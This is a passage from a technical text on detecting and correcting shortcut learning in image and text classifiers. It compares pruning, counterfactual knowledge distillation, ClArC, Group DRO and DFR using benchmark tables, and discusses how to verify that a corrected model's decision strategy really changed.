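E[a²](w − w₀)² + λw²

where a is the activation that feeds the connection and E[a²] is its mean square over the accepted examples. The first term keeps the explanations close to the originals, and the second reduces the network's sensitivity to that activation. The solution is

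w = w₀ · E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

If λ is 0.1, a neuron with a mean square activation of 1 keeps 91% of its influence, and one with a mean square activation of 0.001 keeps 1%. A neuron that responds only to copyright tags does not activate on the accepted photographs, so it loses all its influence, even if nobody knows that the tags exist.

One neuron may respond to both horses and tags, and the basic rule can't separate the two responses. An extended version, PCA-EGEM, so applies the rule to principal components, which are the combinations of neurons along which the activations vary most on the accepted examples. The response to the tag may then lie mostly in components that are barely active on these examples.

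Linhardt and colleagues tested the methods on networks with known shortcuts, using up to 700 accepted images per class, none of which contained the shortcut. In one test, 70% of the training images of the digit 8 had a small mark in the corner. Adding the mark to every test image reduced the original network's accuracy by about 30%, but made almost no difference after either version of the pruning. On skin photographs with coloured patches, only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy by more than 10 points, though it did not completely remove the network's dependence on the patches. Ordinary retraining on images without patches barely changed accuracy on images with them.

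The method also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues added a sentence about the writer's "unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in the training data. The resulting classifier was 92.4% accurate on normal reviews, but 50% when every review ended with that sentence. PCA-EGEM changed these accuracies to 90.1% and 88.8%.

The loss of 2.3 points on normal reviews comes from pruning without knowing what the shortcut is. The rule also weakens valid features that are rare among the accepted examples, especially when there are few accepted examples. After pruning, a blond-hair classifier found more of the blond people in under-detected groups, such as men and people wearing neckties. It found fewer of those who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures, where it had relied on indirect clues because the hair was hard to see.

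The developer cannot measure the benefit of pruning in advance, because there are no examples of the shortcut to test on. Linhardt and colleagues suggest choosing the strongest pruning that lowers validation accuracy by no more than 1% to 5%. One network they studied recognised mountain bikes partly by a grey frame around the picture. No method they tried, including pruning, improved its accuracy on framed pictures. The shortcut was weak, and the damage to valid features probably outweighed the gain.

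EGEM would be a poor choice for the follicle classifier. The follicles in any realistic sample vary in size, so the activations that encode size would be strong on the accepted examples and EGEM would preserve them.

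## Comparing the correction methods when data are scarce

A developer who suspects a shortcut may have only a few hundred images and a handful of exceptions to it. The corrections available then depend on what else the developer has, such as an expert's time, labels for the shortcut, a generative model or computing power.

Comparisons of these methods usually include two baselines that use no explanations. One is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2020. During training, it gives more weight to the groups on which the network's loss has been highest. It relies on strong weight decay and early stopping to keep the network from memorising the rare groups.

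Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023, refits only the network's last layer, on a small dataset with the same number of examples from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the right features and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

### What each method needs

| Method | Judgements or labels | Other requirements | Computing time |
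|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Masks of irrelevant regions for some images | A shortcut with its own region | About five times ordinary training |
| CFKD | Verdicts on counterfactuals | A generative model for this type of image | More than two days for 4,000 counterfactuals from SCE |
| P-ClArC | Shortcut labels for some images | A class with examples both with and without the shortcut | One to two minutes per setting |
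| RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels for some images | A class with examples both with and without the shortcut | Sometimes over 200 passes through the data per setting |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images | Examples in every group | Often several hundred passes, but under two hours |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set | Enough examples in the smallest group, preferably ones the network has not seen | A few passes |

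The times for the last four methods come from Delzer and Bender, who had only 800 training images for most datasets. These times exclude the search for good settings. For P-ClArC, they tried 13 positions in the network, two classes for computing the concept vector, two types of vector and three ways of summarising the activations. That makes 156 combinations, or roughly three to five hours of training. RR-ClArC also needs a penalty strength, and each pass takes 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training. DFR has no extra settings, and for Group DRO they tuned only the weight decay.

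Developers can sometimes use CFKD without training the generative model. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes a version of DiDAE for natural photographs that uses a public dictionary of concepts and a ready-made image generator. In one test, a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars relied partly on a view down the track. After the paper's first author marked that concept as irrelevant, one round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

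### The 2025 comparison

In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with five other methods on five datasets. Four had 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and class, and the fifth was the follicle set. In the Blond dataset, the class is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. DiffAug adds random variations of the training images. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent.

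| Dataset | Original student | DiffAug | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

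CFKD came first on every dataset except Camelyon, where RR-ClArC beat it by 2.6 points. Its lead was large on Square and Smiling but only 4.1 points on Follicles and 1.6 on Blond. Group DRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods received perfect group labels, while CFKD received verdicts from an oracle trained on data without the shortcut.

The table gives one score per combination and does not show how much scores vary between runs. The 2026 paper on faster counterfactuals provides some evidence of this variation for CFKD on Square. Over four random seeds, CFKD with SCE closed an average of 90.6% of the gap between the student's average group accuracy and 100%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. With the older explainer ACE, the mean and standard deviation were both 38.8. CFKD's result on Square is therefore repeatable, at least with a good explainer.

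### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested the same methods, apart from DiffAug, on nine datasets. They made symmetric and asymmetric versions of Square, Smiling, Blond and Camelyon. In the symmetric version, the shortcut has one value in 98% of one class and the opposite value in 98% of the other. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values and the other is split 98% to 2%. A rule based on the shortcut alone is right on 98% of the images in a symmetric dataset but only 74% in an asymmetric one, so using the shortcut improves the student's accuracy less in the asymmetric case.

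Each of these datasets has 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two in each rare group. The test sets have between 1,600 and 20,260 images. Follicles, the ninth dataset, kept its natural proportions.

The study is not an independent replication for the symmetric datasets and Follicles. Thirty of its scores have counterparts in the 2025 table, and 24 of these match to the first decimal place. Newly trained networks would very rarely agree so closely, so the matching scores probably come from the same runs. Bender, who invented CFKD with colleagues, and Delzer are authors of both papers.

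Four of the six differences are in DFR's scores. On Follicles, its score rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, which cut CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. On Blond, it fell from 77.5% to 73.1%. The earlier Blond score would less clearly support Delzer and Bender's conclusion that only CFKD substantially improved the Blond students.

The asymmetric datasets provide the new evidence. The table again gives average group accuracy, with true group labels for every method except CFKD.

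| Asymmetric dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD performed best on two of these four datasets and nearly tied with RR-ClArC on Square. It did not improve results on Camelyon, where DFR, the method that takes the least compute, performed best. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets overall.

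CFKD has a weaker record on worst-group accuracy, scoring highest in four of the nine comparisons. On symmetric Camelyon, its worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC, although their average accuracies differed by less than three points. The worst-group gap matters if that group is cancer patients at one hospital.

Delzer and Bender also ran the two baselines, DFR and Group DRO, under unfavourable conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend running DFR on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets this gave DFR only 32 images, which the student usually classified perfectly already, leaving almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images and the student classified 81.6% of them correctly, which may explain why DFR did so much better there. Group DRO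 normally trains a network from the start, but here Delzer and Bender used it to repair one that had already memorised most of the exceptions.

### Labels found with SpRAy

Developers do not have perfect group labels in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. A developer with no other source of labels could not have used any of the methods compared with CFKD on those four. The table shows average group accuracy for the remaining five, with true labels before the slash and SpRAy labels after it.

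| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Square, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

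SpRAy labels lowered the score in 14 of the 20 comparisons and raised it in five. RR-ClArC's score dropped most, and on Follicles it fell below the uncorrected student's 72.5%. With SpRAy labels, P-ClArC improved the student in all five cases, as it had with true labels on all nine datasets.

### Choosing settings with two validation images

Some of the changes in this table have little to do with label quality. SpRAy's labels for Square were almost perfect, yet they raised RR-ClArC's score on the symmetric version by 7.2 points and lowered P-ClArC's score on the asymmetric version by 9 points. Delzer and Bender attribute this mainly to the choice of settings.

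Every method except CFKD was represented by the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the average by 12.5 points. The more versions are tried, the more likely it is that a poor one scores well by chance. Suppose a poor correction gets 30% of images from the rare groups right. It has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of getting all four such images in a symmetric validation set right. If 156 such corrections are tried and their results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. The networks produced by a real search are related, so the 72% is only an illustration.

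Delzer and Bender found several cases of it:

- On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy favoured applying P-ClArC after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest after the sixth.
- On Follicles, they selected a P-ClArC version that scored 76.6% on the test images. The same settings with a pattern CAV would have scored 81.1%.
- On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the version chosen with true labels. The mislabelled validation images led them to a much worse one.

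Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they had few settings to choose from. CFKD ran mostly on default settings because generating new counterfactuals for each trial would have taken too long. Delzer and Bender tuned only CFKD's number of passes, which they chose using feedback accuracy.

The ClArC methods' scores differ by 7 to 9 points on nearly identical labels, which suggests how noisy those scores are. CFKD leads the best rival by more than 9 points only on the symmetric versions of Square and Smiling. Its high rank on most of the other datasets is still some evidence in its favor, but the order of the methods on any one of them could easily change.

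### Are an oracle and perfect group labels equal help?

Bender and colleagues are right that perfect group labels favoured the methods compared with CFKD in one respect. Someone has to identify the shortcut before anyone can supply these labels, whereas the teacher in CFKD only has to recognise the classes.

In other respects the rival methods got less help. The class of every image is already known, so group labels for 1,000 images add 1,000 yes-or-no facts. They add no new exceptions, so the rivals still had to learn from eight training images in each rare group. The oracle judged about 4,000 new images, using what it had learned from balanced data that the rivals did not have. It also helped select the final network by giving up to 800 verdicts, on four counterfactuals for each of 200 validation images, while the rivals' settings depended on two or four exceptions.

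These are different kinds of knowledge, and we cannot tell from the tables how much of CFKD's lead comes from the method and how much from its teacher. One result suggests that the teacher is not the whole explanation. When shortcut and class were uncorrelated, RR-ClArC, which had no oracle, improved the student about as much as CFKD did, although it needed an extensive search for settings.

Neither paper includes either of two tests that could make the comparison fairer. One would have the oracle label DiffAug's random variations too, to separate the value of counterfactuals from that of the oracle. The other would give each method the same number of expert hours. At 18 seconds per image, 4,000 verdicts take 20 hours and 1,000 shortcut labels take five, so the expert could use the other 15 hours to find more exceptions for DFR.

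### Evidence from other researchers

Bender is an author on every comparison above that includes CFKD. Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmarks have tested many other correction methods and sometimes found that ordinary training does just as well. To their knowledge, none of these benchmarks includes CFKD or RR-ClArC.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) compares RR-ClArC with P-ClArC but not with CFKD. In one set of tests on medical data, RR-ClArC's accuracies on examples with the shortcut were 76%, 96% and 79%, compared with 59%, 92% and 76% for P-ClArC. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, both methods scored between 30% and 43%, within about a point of each other. The best penalty strength for RR-ClArC ranged from 10 to 5 × 10¹² across the experiments. Delzer and Bender searched only up to 10⁷ and may have missed better settings, although their range may have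 been wide enough because the scale of the penalty depends on the network and the data.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests a different way of learning from a teacher model. Its baselines include Group DRO and Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to examples that an initial network got wrong. The baselines used their inventors' recommended settings and were not tuned for the new data, so this comparison may also favour the new method.

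*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) is the closest outside test of the idea behind CFKD. Its method edits suspected shortcuts in images, uses an automatic judge to check that the class has not changed, and trains on the edited images. With a library of exact edits, such as replacing the background, it beat methods that use group labels on two standard benchmarks, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With edits from a generative model, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. These results support correction through edited images, and the weaker performance with generated edits is consistent with CFKD's dependence on its generator.

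Alavi also analyses data with several shortcuts, which neither of the CFKD comparisons covers. In a simplified linear model, each feature pushes the answer towards one class with a fixed strength. Suppose the true feature has a strength of 2, the background 3 and a nearby object 1.5. If only the background is misleading, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 and the model answers correctly. If a correction removes only the object's influence, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the model answers incorrectly. Correcting one shortcut can lower accuracy on some groups, though in this model never on the worst group.

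Uncorrected shortcuts also make the correction less tolerant of the judge's mistakes. The harmful mistake is keeping the old label on an edit that really changed the class, which in CFKD means treating a true counterfactual as false. Suppose the true feature matches the label in 95% of examples and one uncorrected shortcut matches it in 90%. In Alavi's model, some group then fails once the share of such mistakes reaches (0.95 − 0.90) / (2 × 0.95 − 1) = 5.6%. With no uncorrected shortcuts, the limit is 50%.

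### Which method to use

If the shortcut is known and occupies its own region of the image, as a hospital tag does, a few dozen masks and a gradient penalty are a sensible start. Neither CFKD comparison includes a method based on masks, so there is no direct evidence on whether CFKD or a mask-based method would do better.

If the shortcut is known and the smallest group has around 100 examples or more, DFR is worth trying first because it takes minutes. It is also a reasonable choice for a classifier built on a foundation model. On the Camelyon images, Bender and colleagues found that CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points for a network trained from scratch, but by only 1.6 points for a student that kept the foundation model UNI fixed and 2.3 points for one that fine-tuned it.

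When the shortcut is known and only a handful of exceptions are available, P-ClArC is the safer of the two ClArC methods. RR-ClArC can do better, but a developer needs enough exceptions for validation to tell which of its many versions to keep. Setting aside 50 exceptions per rare group would reduce a single image's effect on the average from 12.5 points to 0.5. Collecting that many, if possible, may be more useful than a more elaborate correction.

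CFKD is the best candidate when nobody knows the shortcut, when the shortcut has no exceptions, or when it is a property such as size that no mask can isolate. It requires a generator that can produce convincing images and a teacher who can reliably classify them. A developer can test both on a few hundred counterfactuals before generating and labeling thousands.

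## Checking that the decision strategy has changed

A corrected student can produce better-looking explanations and still rely on the shortcut, because training that rewards agreement with a rationale may increase that agreement without changing what the student's answers depend on.

Suppose a student's score is 2b, where b is the brightness of the background. Its gradient map lies entirely on the background. Training that rewards gradients on the object could turn the score into 2b + 5(o₁ − o₂), where o₁ and o₂ are neighbouring pixels on the object. The size of the gradient is now 2 for the background and 5 for each object pixel, so 10/12, or 83%, of the map lies on the object. But neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness, so the new term is close to zero and the answers still depend on the background.

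Dembinsky and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it.

### Plausibility and behaviour

To compare the two, Dembinsky and colleagues pasted items of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The student had to sort the clothing into ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole picture. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. One test set kept the training correlation. Another assigned the shortcut at random, so it matched the class in 10% of pictures.

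The experiments used the four VisFIS objectives described earlier to train a ResNet-18 from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer. Sufficiency and uncertainty change the training images, while invariance and alignment constrain the gradient map. Each objective had five possible strengths, and the results are medians over several random seeds.

The sufficiency objective, which trains the student on the foreground alone, raised accuracy on the randomised test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It helped most with the coloured squares and with backgrounds that strongly correlated with the class. The gains were smaller for colour casts, which a foreground mask can't remove. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and the benefits of the four objectives did not reliably add up when they were combined.

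Invariance and alignment raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, but they raised plausibility, the share of the attribution map that lies on the clothing, by up to 14 points. The gains were clearest for gradient-based maps, the type used in training, and weaker for LIME and other methods that hide parts of the picture. A developer who looked only at gradient maps would have preferred these two objectives to sufficiency, which changed the student's behaviour more.

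Dembinsky and colleagues also measured fidelity, by replacing pixels with an average value in steps of 5%. They did this once from the highest-scoring pixels down and once from the lowest-scoring up. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here Mᵢ is 1 if the student still gives its original answer after i steps from the top and 0 otherwise, Lᵢ is defined the same way for steps from the bottom, and n is the number of steps. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the first has weight 1 and the tenth has weight 0.17.

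Fidelity, which measures how well a map describes the student, followed neither accuracy nor plausibility. When the background matched the class in 95% of training pictures, sufficiency made the ResNet-18 more accurate on randomised pictures and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested. A fall like this does not mean that the correction failed, because fidelity does not measure whether the student uses the right evidence. An uncorrected student that relies on the coloured square can score very well if its map marks the square.

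The accuracy gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. For each objective, the main results use the strength that gave the highest accuracy on the randomised test set, and a developer may have no such data. Choosing the strength and measuring accuracy on the same pictures also makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. The shortcuts were all artificial, and natural ones might produce a different balance between the objectives.

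### Random rationales that helped

Even a real gain in accuracy does not prove that the rationales caused it. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers written questions about pictures. Such a model can take a shortcut by answering from the question alone, for example saying "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of a banana. In their main dataset, VQA-CPv2, the common answers differ between training and testing, so this shortcut fails on the test questions.

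HINT rewards attention to the regions people consider relevant, and Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) penalises a model when other regions influence the right answer more than those regions do. A study of both methods replaced the human rationales with their opposites or with random scores. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Rationales | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
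| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Opposite of the human ones | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the four kinds of rationale were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training had made the model forget the common answers rather than look at the right regions. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Training without rationales, using a simple penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero, gave 48.9% accuracy on the test questions. The human rationales improved the model's attention somewhat, but for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was still not among the three most relevant.

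Two later papers show that this result does not apply to every use of rationales. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined the four objectives and found that human rationales produced gains that random ones did not. On one dataset, their method's accuracy on questions with a changed distribution of answers was up to 4.7 points higher than that of the earlier methods they compared. They also found that plausible explanations were associated with correct answers only when the explanations were also faithful.

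Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argued that earlier tests had hidden much of the benefit of these methods. VQA models often receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture, and the detector makes mistakes. In their experiments, only about 30% of training questions came with all the relevant objects. If the detector has missed a cow or labelled it as a horse, a rationale can't direct the model to it.

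They added the missing information to the training data and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. With a changed distribution of answers, the VisFIS objectives then raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with a rise from 43.2% to 44.1% under the usual conditions. Accuracy reached only 66.4% when the rationales marked objects by location alone, which often included irrelevant neighbours, so the quality of the rationales mattered. It mattered much less for HINT and SCR, where better rationales added less than a percentage point. This fits the finding that these two methods gain little from the content of the rationales.

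### Attribution as a red herring

Experiments on X-rays provide evidence that attention and accuracy are not always linked outside VQA either. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken from one direction, either front to back or back to front. In the test data, the relationship was reversed.

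The table gives results for the uncorrected network and four corrections. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the gradient map's highest-scoring pixels and the region experts marked, divided by their combined area.

| Training | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.10 |
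| Pixels outside the marked region shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Same internal activations for shuffled and original images (ActDiff) | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the difference between class scores (GradMask) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff had the highest AUC, although its maps agreed with the experts slightly less than the uncorrected network's did. GradMask's maps agreed with the experts most, but it classified no better than guessing. On a second X-ray task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and map agreement, and on artificial pictures with a shortcut in the corner the two measures rose together. The relationship between them therefore depends on the data. Viviano and colleagues suggest that some of the shortcuts may lie inside the marked regions. They also caution that their samples were small and that their training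 and test data differed greatly.

### Accuracy by group

If labels for the shortcut are available, a developer can first compare accuracy on every group before and after correction. The gaps between groups of the same class are more informative than the average. Suppose a student that classifies follicles is right on 95% of small primordial and big growing follicles, but on 45% of big primordial and small growing ones. After correction, it is right on 70% of every group. Average group accuracy is 70% both times, but the gap has shrunk from 50 points to zero, so size no longer affects how often the student is right.

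As described earlier, this test can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has labelled, and it is imprecise when groups are small. One group may also be harder to classify than another.

### Data with the shortcut randomised

A developer can also test the student on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. These can be collected or made by editing existing images. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to models that answer questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one training set, every red square was to the left of the circle, so a model could ignore the circle and count all the red squares.

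A model trained on this set scored 100% on similar pictures, but 49% on pictures that also had red squares in the wrong places. It still scored 100% on questions that did not involve position, so the test also showed where the fault was. Explanations were much less useful. MultiViz, a tool for models that combine text and images, put about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects, both for this model and for one that had learned the correct rule. Another tool, MultiSHAP, put 69% of its attribution on those objects for the faulty model and 62% for the correct one.

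A test that randomises only follicle size would not detect a student that has switched from size to another shortcut, such as the colour of the stain. Editing can also leave visible traces, and a student may do badly simply because the edited images look unfamiliar. In the plant disease study, the measured benefit of correction depended heavily on which replacement background was used.

### The foreground and the shortcut on their own

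If the shortcut and the object can be separated, the developer can test the student on each alone. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract accuracy on shortcut-only pictures from accuracy on foreground-only pictures, so a positive result means the student does better with the object. For ResNet-18 with a coloured square as the shortcut, the result was negative at all three correlations before correction. Sufficiency shifted the result most reliably towards the object.

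The difference between foreground-only and shortcut-only accuracy can improve even if the student gets worse at recognising the object, so it is important to look at both accuracies. For example, if foreground-only accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and shortcut-only accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the difference rises from −20 to +10 points.

The comparison also favours sufficiency, because that objective trains the student on foreground-only pictures like those in the test. The student could learn to handle these pictures and still use the shortcut in complete ones. Its gains on complete pictures with a random shortcut are stronger evidence that its strategy changed.

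Using ordinary test data, Ying and colleagues measured accuracy on important features alone, uncertainty without those features, and how stable the answers were when unimportant features changed. None of these measures predicted accuracy on differently distributed data better than ordinary accuracy did.

### New counterfactuals after correction

Counterfactuals generated after correction can show which features the student now uses, without requiring shortcut labels or a mask. In the 2025 experiments by Bender and colleagues, the explainer turned "not blond" portraits into "blond" ones by changing the make-up before correction and the hair afterward. The researchers had intended to study gender as the shortcut, so group labels for gender would not have directly measured reliance on make-up.

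A few convincing pairs are weak evidence that the strategy has changed, because the explainer may miss other ways to change the student's answer. The student also trained on this explainer's images, so it may have learned to ignore the particular way this explainer enlarges a follicle without learning to ignore size in general. A second explainer, preferably with a different generative model, makes the check more independent.

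### A random teacher as a control

A developer can test whether the feedback itself helped by repeating the correction with random verdicts or random masks. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of training rounds and the search for settings. If the random version does about as well, as it did for HINT and SCR, the improvement must have another cause.

The control is less informative when random feedback does harm, as it did in the 2025 experiment, because even a mediocre teacher then looks good by comparison. Correctly labelled random variations of the training images, like those from DiffAug, can serve as a second control. Beating both controls shows that the verdicts were useful, but the student may still rely partly on the shortcut, or on another one that the teacher never saw.

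### Feedback accuracy

These tests are too laborious to repeat after every round, and some need labels that the developer lacks. In 2023, Bender and colleagues proposed feedback accuracy as a running measure. The explainer generates counterfactuals from validation images, and feedback accuracy is the share that the teacher accepts as true. It can be informative even if all the validation images contain the shortcut, because the explainer creates combinations of features that are missing from them.

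In one test on portraits, a shift in brightness always matched hair colour. As correction proceeded, feedback accuracy and accuracy on test portraits without this correlation both rose, while validation accuracy fell. Choosing the student with the best validation accuracy would therefore have favoured the brightness shortcut. On the colorectal tissue images, feedback accuracy peaked at the same time as true test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

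The oracles in these experiments were trained on data without the shortcut. In the earlier invented example, using an oracle that shared the student's shortcut gave a feedback accuracy of 83%, when the correct value was 30%.

Such an oracle also hides later progress. If t is the true share, e the share of true counterfactuals that the teacher rejects, and m the share of false ones that it accepts, the reported figure is

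t(1 − e) + (1 − t)m

The oracle that shares the shortcut rejects 9% of true counterfactuals and accepts 80% of false ones, while the oracle with independent errors misjudges 9% of each kind. The table shows what each would report as the student improves.

| Share of counterfactuals that are true | Oracle with independent errors | Oracle that shares the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 83% |
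| 70% | 66% | 88% |
| 100% | 91% | 91% |

The oracle that shares the shortcut makes the student look almost fully corrected before correction starts, and makes a large improvement look small. A person can reveal the problem and estimate e and m by checking some accepted and some rejected counterfactuals. The formula can then give a corrected estimate of t, but for this oracle it requires dividing by 1 − 0.09 − 0.80 = 0.11, which makes any sampling error about nine times larger, so replacing the oracle would be better.

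A good teacher can't make up for a poor explainer, since feedback accuracy covers only the changes that the explainer finds. If the explainer rarely changes follicle size, feedback accuracy may be high even though the student still uses size to classify.

### When to stop

The student with the highest feedback accuracy may not come from the last round. A developer who uses this score to decide when to stop has to allow for chance. With 200 counterfactuals per round and a feedback accuracy of about 66%, the difference between two rounds typically varies by about 5 points through sampling alone. A 2-point change is therefore too small to justify continuing after a rise or discarding the newest student after a fall. It is reasonable to pause after two or three rounds without a clear rise.

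The target for feedback accuracy should be the score the teacher would give a perfect student, which is 91% for either oracle in the table. If accuracy levels off near that score, a person should check a sample of the accepted counterfactuals, and the developer should then run whichever behavioural tests the data allow. The images for these tests should not have been used in training or in choosing settings.

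If feedback accuracy levels off far below the limit, or rises while results on the behavioural tests don't improve, more rounds with the same explainer and teacher are unlikely to help. The developer can change the explainer or the teacher, or look for real exceptions to the shortcut. Continuing can make the student worse, particularly if the suspected shortcut was never a problem. When Viviano and colleagues applied ActDiff to pneumonia data in which the direction of the X-ray did not predict the disease, AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. In such a case, the developer should keep the original student.
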